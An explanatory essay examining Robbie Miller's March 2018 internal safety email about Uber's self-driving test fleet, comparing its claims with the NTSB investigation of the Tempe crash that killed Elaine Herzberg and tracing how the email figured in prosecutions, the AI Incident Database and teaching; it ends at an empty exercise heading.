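# Robbie Miller's Uber Email as a Case Study in Internal Safety Warnings

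## What the email said and how it became public

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent seven executives and lawyers an 890-word email warning that the company's self-driving test cars were unsafe. Five days later one of those cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The email stayed inside Uber until December 2018, when the technology news site The Information published it.

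The cars belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested the company's self-driving vehicles. They were Volvo XC90 SUVs that Uber ATG had fitted with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drove the car along mapped routes. The system was still in development, so an employee called the vehicle operator sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and took over when needed. The press usually calls this person a safety driver or backup driver. A second operator sat alongside and logged events until autumn 2017, when Uber moved to one operator per car.

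About 40 of the cars were based in Tempe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The unit was in a hurry. It aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, according to a press report quoted in Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018). Local managers also wanted to give Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a glitch-free ride in April. As of March, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona.

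On the evening of March 18, Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when a test car hit her. The automated driving system was active, and the vehicle operator had been at work in the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Tempe police found that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Uber suspended its self-driving tests, and prosecutors later charged Vasquez.

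### Who Miller was

Miller had worked around such vehicles for about a decade, much of it with the engineer Anthony Levandowski. Their partnership began at Google Street View in 2007 and continued at Levandowski's mapping start-up, 510 Systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pronto vows to deliver despite charges against founder* (2019). Google bought 510 Systems in 2011 and made Miller a programme manager for its self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Early in 2016 he followed Levandowski to Otto, a self-driving truck start-up that Uber soon bought.

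By March 2018 Miller was operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks, so he was writing about the car programme from outside it. According to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018), his email described the truck project's safety procedures as relatively good and the car programme's as extremely inadequate. A reader might discount this comparison a little, since Miller was judging his own programme against another.

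Miller's later employment also bears on his motives. He left Uber on March 16 for another job, and by December he was working at Pronto, a truck technology company led by Levandowski. Uber had fired Levandowski after he declined to testify in Waymo's lawsuit over stolen secrets. Miller became Pronto's chief safety officer. He then became its chief executive in August 2019, when federal prosecutors charged Levandowski with stealing trade secrets from Google, as Axios reported in *CEO indictment hangs over latest startup Pronto.ai* (2019).

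Pronto was developing a driver-assistance kit for trucks with human drivers and stood to gain from doubts about driverless vehicles. In April 2019 Miller published a study concluding that self-driving test cars crashed more often than ordinary motorists. In it he praised Pronto, his employer, and *Uber Whistleblower* (2019), an article in The Truth About Cars, raised the question of how much of the study was a sales pitch.

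That suspicion is harder to apply to the email than to its publication. Miller addressed the email to people inside Uber who could act on it, and the Los Angeles Times dates Pronto's founding to July 2018, four months later. That date is not quite certain, because Axios called the company a year and a half old in August 2019, which would put its founding close to the time of the email. The email was published in the same month that Pronto first announced itself, and Pronto's announcement of Miller's promotion later mentioned it, according to Truckinginfo's *Autonomous Trucking Startup's New Chief Is Closing the Curtain on Safety Theater*. Miller's long tie to Levandowski is reason enough to want corroboration. The Information sought it from 15 former and five current Uber employees, who backed the email's assertions, as Gizmodo Australia reported.

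### The text

The known recipients are Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber ATG, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. Press coverage describes the other five only as executives and lawyers. The Information published the whole email below its article, behind a paywall, and other outlets mostly published extracts. One of the longest extracts, on the cycling news site road.cc, contains the core of the complaint.

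Miller began by writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of "poor behavior of the operator or the AV [autonomous vehicle] technology". Quotations of that sentence often leave out the mention of the technology. The Verge, in *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018), quoted only the words about the operator as the usual cause, which makes the email look like a complaint only about staff.

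He then wrote, "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February," and "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." The two figures are roughly consistent. Uber had boasted in December 2017 that its cars had driven their second million miles in 100 days, or 10,000 miles a day. At that pace, a fleet that hit something every 15,000 miles would do so about every day and a half. That is close to the rate of damage Miller reported, though he may have counted collisions and damage differently. Neither figure shows severity, since even a scraped bumper counts as damage.

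Miller wrote that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal for vehicle operators, and that "several" of them "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained". The Information dropped "several" and "appear" in its opening paragraph, writing that the backup drivers as a group "weren't properly trained", and later accounts often follow that version.

The rest of the complaint concerned near misses and how slowly Uber ATG investigated them. In November 2017 one of the cars nearly caused a crash. According to Packt, Miller wrote a report and pressed the car team to investigate, but the team ignored him, and someone told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time". The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* is more exact, reporting that the investigation of a near collision in late 2017 took two weeks. BBC News's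 *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* mentions a case, perhaps the same one, in which the cars avoided a collision only because a driver in the next lane swerved.

In another incident, in Pittsburgh, a test car left the road and drove along the sidewalk for several metres. Miller wrote that this was "essentially ignored" for days, until he raised it with other managers. He added that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its entire fleet for weeks or longer over the same behaviour. The date of the incident is uncertain. The headline of Linder (2018), *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash*, places it days before Herzberg's death, but the article uses "days before" only for the email.

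Miller's main recommendation was to put two people back in every car, so that the driver could watch the road while the other person monitored the software and logged its errors. Uber had stopped using two-person crews a few months earlier.

He also wanted a much smaller fleet. "I suspect an 85% reduction in fleet size wouldn't slow development," he wrote, arguing that the cars already collected more data than the developers needed. Some later accounts state this estimate more firmly. The Los Angeles Times reported that Miller called on Uber to cut the fleet by 85 percent, while BBC News reported that he recommended a cut of up to that size.

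Miller's other proposals concerned what should happen after something went wrong. He wanted Uber ATG to stop testing after any accident and to review every incident immediately, however minor. He also wanted more staff to have access to the database of incident reports, and everyone on the project, from developers to vehicle operators, to have the authority to ground the fleet if they saw a safety problem. He told the executives to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety" (quoted in Corbett (2018), *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). After he left, he repeated his point about grounding in a 2019 podcast interview quoted in Streetsblog USA's *BRAKE TIME* (2019). He said that a company with hundreds of vehicles had to be able to bring them all back and leave its safety drivers idle for weeks.

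Accounts of the email often include two other figures that probably did not come from it: vehicle operators had to take control every one to three miles, and near misses happened as often as every 100 miles. Smart Cities Dive attributes the takeover figure to Miller's email. The Verge, which Smart Cities Dive cites elsewhere in the same piece, gives both figures in a passage about the email but introduces them with "reportedly" and does not quote Miller for either. The extracts in BBC News, Gizmodo Australia and road.cc contain neither figure. Both most likely came from The Information's interviews with employees, and anyone citing them should credit The Information's reporting unless they appear in the full text of the email.

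The Information also suggested that Meyhofer put too much weight on miles driven as a measure of progress. That would explain why the fleet was larger than the developers could use, but it is a journalist's inference about Meyhofer's priorities, and Miller may not have offered it himself.

### Whether anyone answered

Sources told The Information that Miller's superior had assured him the team would review the issue, as Gizmodo Australia reported. Uber gave Linder a similar account, saying that a manager answered Miller by email, promised to look into his concerns and mentioned a plan for reviewing them. According to road.cc, Miller had this assurance before he left, which means within three days of sending the email. Many retellings omit this reply and say that Uber ignored the email. The Drive wrote that executives reportedly did so, and The Week, in *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers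 before fatal crash*, relayed a Daily Mail report that none of the executives who received it ever responded. Both statements may be true of the executives, since the reply came from someone below them.

Uber had an obvious interest in saying that someone replied, but its account fits what The Information heard from its own sources. The company described only a plan to review the claims and did not tell Linder of any change to road testing before the crash. The executives reportedly did not reply, but a manager did and promised a review. The use of "ignored" for the email's reception may come partly from Miller's own phrase about the sidewalk incident, which described how Uber ATG had handled that event.

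It is hard to judge how much a review could have achieved in five days. Uber could have parked most of the fleet just by ordering it, but would have needed staff to put a second person back in each car. Miller, the person most likely to press for either step, left on March 16.

### Publication and return to the road

The Information published the email on December 10, 2018, almost nine months after the crash, in an article by Amir Efrati headlined "How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster". Miller became known as a whistleblower, in the broad sense of an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger. In March 2018 he had gone to Uber's management, not to a regulator or a newspaper as many readers will assume from the word.

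In its public statement, Uber did not dispute anything in the email. A spokesperson said the team was working to resume self-driving on public roads "safely and responsibly", and that testing would restart only after Uber had made its safety improvements and the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation had given permission. Uber also told reporters that it had included Miller's concerns in its internal safety review after Herzberg's death.

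Later coverage introduced several errors. The Week dated the email to February, perhaps because Miller's line about damaged cars refers to that month. Packt dated the crash to March 19, and Sherman (2018) gave April in the headline of *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* but March in the text. Alphr's *Uber aware cars were “routinely in accidents” just days before fatal accident* reported Miller as writing that a car "was hit" every other day during testing, but he wrote that a car was "damaged" "nearly" every other day "in February". Gizmodo Australia and road.cc called Herzberg a cyclist, though she was on foot.

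Accounts of when Uber resumed testing also conflict, mostly because it did so in two steps. In July 2018 the cars returned to public roads with people driving them. The Verge reported that by then each car carried two people and a system that monitored the driver's attention. On December 20, ten days after The Information's article, Uber put cars back on Pittsburgh streets in self-driving mode for the first time since March. The Drive had described the plan as a one-mile loop between two Uber offices, with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour.

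Many of Miller's recommendations were in place by the time testing resumed, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). It is difficult to say how much the email contributed, because the fatal crash, which happened while the car's only operator was looking at a phone, was reason enough for Uber to put a second person back in the car.

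## Checking the email against the crash investigation

The NTSB adopted its final report on November 19, 2019, twenty months after the crash. The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures at Uber ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other two contributing factors were outside the company. Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee automated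 vehicle testing.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticized its probable cause for blaming Vasquez and leaving out the contributing factors. Miller's complaints about oversight, staffing and culture correspond to those factors, so anyone who quotes only the probable cause will miss most of the overlap with his email.

The NTSB's final report does not mention Miller or his email. The *Vehicle Automation Report* and the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, two of the NTSB's factual reports in the public docket (the investigation's evidence file), do not mention them either. A researcher would also have to search the docket's interviews and attachments to rule out a mention. The board did not set out to test Miller's claims, and its evidence is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

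### Accident counts

Damage "nearly every other day" in February means about 14 events. At one collision per 15,000 miles, 14 collisions would take 210,000 miles of driving.

The NTSB gave no mileage for the fleet. The closest figure in its final report is about 50,000 trips by Uber's test cars around the 11.2-mile Tempe loop where the crash happened. That is about 560,000 miles on one route, but the report does not break the trips down by month, so the figure cannot be used to check the February estimate.

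According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the crash that killed Herzberg. That is about two a month, a seventh of the rate Miller reported for February. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car. The test cars hit something only twice. One hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane, and another hit a parked car after its operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle.

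A rough mileage estimate shows the same gap. If Uber's cars had driven two million miles by December 2017 and continued at 10,000 miles a day, they had driven nearly three million by the time of the crash. Thirty-seven events over that distance is about one every 80,000 miles, while Miller wrote of one every 15,000.

The two counts most likely differ because they cover different things. Uber's 37 events all involved cars in autonomous mode. Miller wrote about damage to cars and blamed operators as well as the technology, so he may have included accidents that happened while people were driving. Operators drove by hand whenever a car was off its mapped routes and when they were mapping new ones. However, Uber did not separate the two modes strictly, since it counted the collision with the parked car even though the operator had just taken over.

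Minor damage could account for much of the rest. Uber ATG's disciplinary policy listed hitting a curb as an example of the lowest level of infraction. Hitting a curb can damage a wheel, and Miller might have counted that damage while Uber might have left it off a list of crashes. February may also have been an unusually bad or busy month, while the average of two a month covers a year and a half in which the fleet was growing.

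Uber's list may also have been incomplete. The company supplied it, and the NTSB's reports do not describe any independent check or specify how serious an event had to be for inclusion. This is a reason for caution about the figure of 37, but not evidence that Uber hid anything. The two counts cannot be reconciled without a damage log for February that shows who or what was driving each time, so the NTSB's number should not be used to confirm or refute Miller's.

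The list is even less useful for checking the email's claims about near misses. None of the 37 events matches the car that drove along a Pittsburgh sidewalk or the near collision of late 2017, presumably because neither involved an impact. The NTSB made no finding on how quickly Uber ATG investigated such events. The main corroboration for that part of the email is still what current and former employees told The Information.

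### Discipline, vetting and training

Miller complained that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal. The NTSB published figures for only one kind of infraction, phone use. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG reviewed video from operator-facing cameras and caught 18 vehicle operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

Dismissal in half of cases is more than "rarely", so these figures would count against Miller if he had been writing about misconduct in general. But Uber ATG looks lenient by its own rules, because nine people kept their jobs after an offence in the highest of its three levels of infraction. That level covered any physical use of a phone while operating a test car, as well as using drugs at the wheel, and the penalty was dismissal. The separate phone policy was looser and allowed discipline "up to and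 including termination".

Poor driving mostly fell into the lower levels. An operator who hit a curb received retraining. One who sped or ran a red light might also receive retraining, and risked dismissal for another infraction within 90 days. Uber ATG could therefore keep an operator who had several infractions, much as Miller described, without breaking its own policy. The NTSB did not say how often that happened.

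The figure of 18 is also a minimum. Uber ATG, which had 254 vehicle operators in Tempe alone, had no record of how often it checked the videos. It told investigators that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction.

The NTSB's evidence on training is more favourable to Uber. New operators took a course of at least three weeks, which included practice on a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Vasquez completed the course and had driven the Tempe loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The board ruled out her licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

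That finding concerns one operator, while Miller wrote that "several" appeared to lack proper vetting or training, so it does not show that he was wrong about the others. But the crash is poor evidence for this claim, because Vasquez knew how to do the job but was not doing it.

The evidence on vetting is mixed. Uber ATG checked applicants' driving and criminal records, and Vasquez's traffic violations were few enough or old enough to meet its standard. But the company had stopped following its policy of testing new employees for drugs. According to the operations report, no one who joined after May 2017 took such a test before starting work. Vasquez joined in June and never took one. The NTSB found no sign that drugs affected her driving, but it cited the lapse as evidence of a weak safety culture.

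### Oversight and the missing second operator

The NTSB's findings on supervision were the closest to Miller's view. Uber ATG had put a camera facing the operator in every test car, but its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. The company had never disciplined her and gave her a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

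On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue where the car hit Herzberg about 23 minutes later. One night's video does not show what she did on other shifts, but regular checks would have given Uber ATG a chance to find out.

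Nobody at Uber ATG worked solely on managing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also acting as safety manager, without experience in safety management. The unit had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division and no formal safety plan.

Miller's main recommendation, two people in every car, also has strong support in the final report. Uber ATG combined the two jobs into one in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with a tablet that made it easier to log events. The company told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Other developers chose differently. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise was using two people per car.

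The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made logging easier. It still concluded that the switch to one operator gave that person more to do, including tasks that required looking away from the road, and removed a layer of protection. A second person could have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention. In the board's view, Uber ATG's poor supervision made this loss worse. Because no one sat in the next seat or reviewed the video, an operator could watch a television show for a whole trip without anyone noticing.

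Others at Uber shared Miller's worry. Press reports said that employees had objected to the single-operator policy, though the NTSB's final report does not mention their objections. The press reports suggest that the issue had come up inside the company before March 2018.

Comments that former operators made after the crash are weaker evidence of an earlier warning, because the operators already knew the outcome. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Ian Bennett, who worked as a backup operator in Pittsburgh from 2016 to 2017, as saying that "it was easy to get complacent with the system". Bennett and two other former operators, who knew the work well, believed that more attention to such human factors could have prevented the death.

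### The software

The Information reported that Miller had warned executives that the software was dangerous, but the extracts the press quoted do not identify the faults that contributed to the March 18 crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
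| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

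Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber ATG also hadn't designed it to expect that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. This was surprising because operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers and the company trained them for it.

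The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required braking harder than Uber ATG's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber ATG called action suppression. The pause gave the system time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

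When the second was up, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber ATG had designed it not to brake hard just to lessen an impact, so with 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. Vasquez took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Leftlane News reported in December 2018 that the system identified the pedestrian seconds before the crash and that programming changes stopped it from braking. The NTSB later corrected the first claim, finding that the system detected an object in good time but misjudged what it was and where it was going. Braking suppression delayed the system's response only in the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

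Uber ATG had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. But the NTSB also cited track tests in which a standard XC90 avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

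Miller's proposals might have exposed some of these faults. If Uber ATG had promptly reviewed every incident, engineers might have noticed how the software handled people who crossed mid-block, but that would have taken time. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. The result came from Uber's own simulation, which used software from September 2018, six months after the crash.

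### Could Uber have prevented the crash?

The headline of Corbett's article attributed to Miller the claim that the accident could have been prevented. Miller wrote the email five days before the crash, so he could not have made that claim in it. The claim also combines the question of whether someone could have avoided the crash with the question of whether acting on the email would have done so.

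The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The lower figure allows for a bend in the road, since a driver coming out of it might not have looked towards her until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the point of impact. The board calculated that the operator could still have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight.

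That estimate is cautious, because at the speed and braking force the board assumed, the car needed only about 70 feet to stop. An operator could have reacted slightly later and still missed her. Vasquez looked up too late, about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, went further in a separate statement, calling the crash "predictable and avoidable".

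It is less certain that a second operator would have prevented the crash, and the NTSB did not say so. Under the old arrangement, the second person spent part of the time looking at a laptop and might have missed Herzberg too. The stronger argument is that Vasquez would have been unlikely to stream a television show for the whole trip with a colleague in the next seat, and without the phone she would probably have been watching the road.

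The second question also depends on what Uber could have done in the time available. Miller sent the email on a Tuesday, and the crash happened just before ten o'clock the following Sunday night, which left three full working days and a weekend. Uber could not have rewritten the software or built a safety department that quickly. After the crash, it took nine months to return to public roads in self-driving mode, and it expected to need four or five years to put a full safety management system in place.

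Miller's two main proposals supported each other, since cutting the fleet would have freed the operators needed to put a second person in each car. An 85 percent cut would have left six of Tempe's 40 cars on the road, requiring 12 operators at a time. The site had 254, in ten teams of about 25. Many already knew the second job, because Uber ATG had trained people for both seats until the previous autumn. The cut alone would also have made it much less likely that a test car was on North Mill Avenue when Herzberg crossed.

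Miller's proposal to stop testing after any accident could have worked even faster. If cars were still being damaged at February's rate, a rule adopted on March 14 would probably have halted testing before the weekend. Whether the cars would still have been parked on Sunday night depends on how long each stop would have lasted.

It is therefore reasonable to say that Uber could have prevented the crash, and that several of Miller's proposals would have made it less likely. The claim that heeding the email would have saved Herzberg is stronger, because it assumes that executives would have acted within days on a message that, as far as the quoted extracts show, did not ask them to ground the fleet at once. An ordinary review, such as the one a manager had promised Miller, could easily have lasted beyond Sunday. To be confident of preventing the crash, Uber would have had to suspend testing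 on public roads before investigating, as it did at all its sites on March 19.

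## How the email has been used in court, incident databases and teaching

The Information published Miller's email three months before a prosecutor decided that Uber had no criminal liability and 21 months before other prosecutors charged Vasquez. Her lawyers later relied partly on a warning from an Uber whistleblower, who was almost certainly not Miller.

### The decision not to charge Uber

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so the case went to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, returned it on March 4, 2019. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why.

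Her short letter does not mention Miller or any internal warning. She wrote that her office had reviewed all the evidence presented to it but did not list that evidence, so the letter does not show whether she considered the email. She also wrote it eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Her decision therefore does not establish that she judged the email unimportant.

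Polk thought the collision video probably gave an inaccurate picture of the events, and she also recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when. With Uber out of the case, that question was mainly about Vasquez.

### The whistleblower in Vasquez's case

Vasquez's lawyers say a Maricopa County grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in August 2020. Houck's Arizona State Law Journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, dates the charge to September 15.

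In 2021 defense lawyers Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. Their motion, *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, described a recorded 48-minute phone call in which an Uber employee warned the Tempe detective in charge of the case not to trust the company. The employee called shortly after the crash and said he had already spoken to the NTSB.

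The lawyers did not name the caller, but the details do not fit Miller. The caller was a technical program manager, while Miller was an operations manager. The caller received an email that Khosrowshahi sent on March 19 and searched for Uber's safety documents after the crash, but Miller had left the company on March 16. The caller had also emailed his superiors about inattentive operators two years before the crash, when Uber did not yet own Otto, the start-up through which Miller joined. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* also treated the caller and Miller as two people. Neither the lawyers' account of the facts nor their legal argument mentions Miller or his email.

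The caller and Miller agreed on several points. The caller said that Uber had moved to one operator per car without an approved safety assessment because it wanted to log more miles faster. He said that there were far too few shift leaders to do the spot-checks expected of them, and that some operators had fallen asleep in the cars. He also made claims about the technology that do not appear in the published extracts of Miller's email. He said that Bosch, which made the steering system, had required an alert for operators who took their hands off the wheel, and that Uber built the alert and then removed it. He also said that Uber had at one point told developers to make the cars travel five miles per hour over the speed limit.

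The caller's email, from about 2016, proposed technical and procedural ways to keep operators attentive. He said Uber rejected them because of "concerns about perception". If that is accurate, the email is in one respect more damaging than Miller's, because Uber had about two years to act on it rather than five days. But the account comes from defence lawyers, who chose the parts of a long call that helped their client. The caller also knew about the crash when he spoke to the detective, so the 2016 email would be much better evidence than the call of what he had foreseen. According to the lawyers, he offered documents to support his claims, but the detective never asked for them.

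The best-known line in the motion also reached the court through the caller and the defence, and anyone quoting it should say so. The lawyers opened with it, attributing it to a March 19 email from Khosrowshahi: "We can afford to make mistakes. We can't afford to slow down." Phoenix New Times noted that they did not say where the line came from, but a later passage of the motion presents it as an email the caller received.

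### What the lawyers argued

Arizona prosecutors must give a grand jury any "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to deter it from finding probable cause. Vasquez's lawyers argued that the phone call met this test. The caller had explained to the detective why a person alone in a self-driving car, at night and on a familiar loop, was likely to stop paying attention, and had given him an expert's name. Negligent homicide requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The lawyers reasoned that Vasquez's inattention could not be a gross deviation if the job typically caused inattention. The grand jury heard nothing about the call or about automation complacency.

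This reasoning is incomplete because the reasonable-person standard describes how people should behave, so a common lapse can still be serious. The caller allowed that the operator might bear some of the blame. The lawyers also went beyond the NTSB's report when they wrote that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the board's top ten concerns. They relied on the order of a numbered list of findings that the board had not ranked by importance, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause. The lawyers were on firmer ground with their narrower complaint that grand jurors had asked about Uber's conduct, but nobody gave them the insider's recorded account that the police had.

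That complaint may explain why the lawyers used the caller and not Miller. They had to show that the state held back evidence, and prosecutors had disclosed the recording to them. A prosecutor could also have used Miller's email against Vasquez. It showed that Uber's executives had been warned, but in it Miller put much of the blame for accidents on "poor behavior of the operator" and complained that Uber rarely dismissed people for it.

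One passage in the motion is relevant to Miller's accident figures, although the lawyers didn't connect the two. Operators used to switch off Volvo's emergency braking by hand before leaving the parking garage. The lawyers wrote that there were so many minor accidents on the way out that Uber changed the procedure and told operators the braking was now on full time. In fact, it still switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

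Operators were probably driving manually when they left the garage, so these accidents may explain part of the gap between Miller's February rate and Uber's list. The lawyers cited no source for the accidents, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### The dispute over the phones

The lawyers also disputed that Vasquez had been watching television. They said that her personal phone, in a gold case, was on the passenger seat streaming *The Voice*, and that she was only listening to it, which Uber allowed. The phone near her right knee was her work phone, in a black case. Uber required her to use it to follow messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat app.

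If they were right, the case for Miller's main recommendation is stronger. Vasquez would have been looking down because Uber had given one person too many tasks, and a colleague in the next seat could have read the messages instead. But according to the NTSB, her personal phone was near the centre console. Phoenix New Times also pointed out that just after the crash Vasquez told police she had been monitoring the self-driving interface, which is not the same as reading Slack.

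*Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022) quoted the prosecutors' written reply to the motion. They wrote that Vasquez was free to present her account at trial, but that the state did not have to give a grand jury "every alternative theory of events that might potentially be exculpatory". Tempe police said they stood by their investigation.

ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reported in 2022 that a judge had denied the motion. The county attorney's office told ABC15 that the court had already ruled on the lawyers' complaints and that trials belonged in a courtroom, not in the media. The ruling left the indictment in place, but it was not a verdict on what the caller said about Uber because, as the lawyers acknowledged, a defendant cannot use this kind of motion to argue that the evidence was too weak.

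The defence then put less emphasis on the caller in public. In their June 13, 2022 letter demanding that the county attorney dismiss the charge, Kratter and Morrison relied on the phones and did not mention him.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow's Associated Press report, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Houck describes the offence as an undesignated felony, which an Arizona court can later reduce to a misdemeanour. Because of the plea, no jury weighed the caller's account or Miller's email.

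The email would have fit more naturally in a civil lawsuit, since it bears directly on what Uber's managers knew. But Uber settled with Herzberg's family on March 28, 2018, more than eight months before The Information published the email. Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in suits for damages, as Vasquez's lawyers noted, so a plaintiff would have had to rely on other evidence, such as the company's own documents.

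### Incident 4

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists the crash as *Incident 4*. The entry has 25 reports, and none has a headline about the email.

The main reason is probably timing. Twenty-two of the reports date from 2018 and, judging by their subjects, all came out before December. They cover the crash, the settlement, the software, Uber's departure from Arizona and the police file on Vasquez. Only three are recent enough to discuss the email: a 2019 article in The Register about the software's failure to account for jaywalkers, a 2021 trucking article about liability, and Wired's 2022 feature about Vasquez. None of the headlines mentions Miller, though they often refer to the television show.

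The classification narrows the record further. The entry uses a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts AI risks into seven broad domains and 23 subdomains. A machine assigned the labels:

| Field | Label for Incident 4 |
|---|---|
| Domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Main cause | AI |
| Timing | Post-deployment |
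| Intent | Unintentional |

Most of these labels are defensible. The software did fail to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and nobody intended to hit her. "Post-deployment" is more doubtful, because Uber ATG was still developing the system and was testing it on public roads. The bigger problem is that the taxonomy records only one main cause. Naming a human as the cause would fit the NTSB's probable cause better, but it would still leave out Uber's management.

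Such a record can be accurate and still leave out a warning. The database organises its material around harmful events, and the email, sent five days before the crash, was not one. Reports accumulate while a crash is in the news, but internal documents often surface months later. The labels therefore describe what failed on the night. A search by these labels for cases in which managers had been warned would miss this one, and a count of causes would include it under weak technology.

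The database selects the entry's links to similar incidents by wording, so they do not help readers find other cases in which an insider gave a warning. The links lead to Tesla Autopilot crashes, a collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus, and Uber self-driving cars running red lights.

Users can submit new reports to the database, so someone could easily fix the missing coverage by adding one of the December 2018 articles. The labels would need a separate field for earlier warnings, with the date, the sender's role, the recipients and any response. For Incident 4, that field should record that a manager promised Miller a review, so that the entry does not repeat the claim that nobody answered.

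### Choosing a text for teaching

Academic writers can discuss the crash without mentioning Miller's warning. Houck uses the crash to discuss the line between Level 3 automation, in which a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, in which the car can handle its permitted routes without one. That distinction concerns what the operator must do, whereas Miller's email is more useful for teaching how the company chose, supervised and supported the operator. Houck also writes that the system failed to notify the operator. It did sound an alert, but too late to help.

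Teachers without a subscription to The Information will have to work from extracts, and some of these are unreliable. Besides giving the wrong month, The Week inserted the word "nearly" into a quotation from Miller about hitting things every 15,000 miles. Fortune (2018) joined two of his sentences, so that his general explanation for accidents became an explanation of the damage in February. Leftlane News's summary mentioned the drivers' "poor behavior" but not the technology. Phoenix New Times called the crashes in the email minor, but the published extracts do not say how serious they were. The long extract on road.cc is a better starting point, and students can compare it with these versions to see how a warning changes as people repeat it.

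### A class exercise

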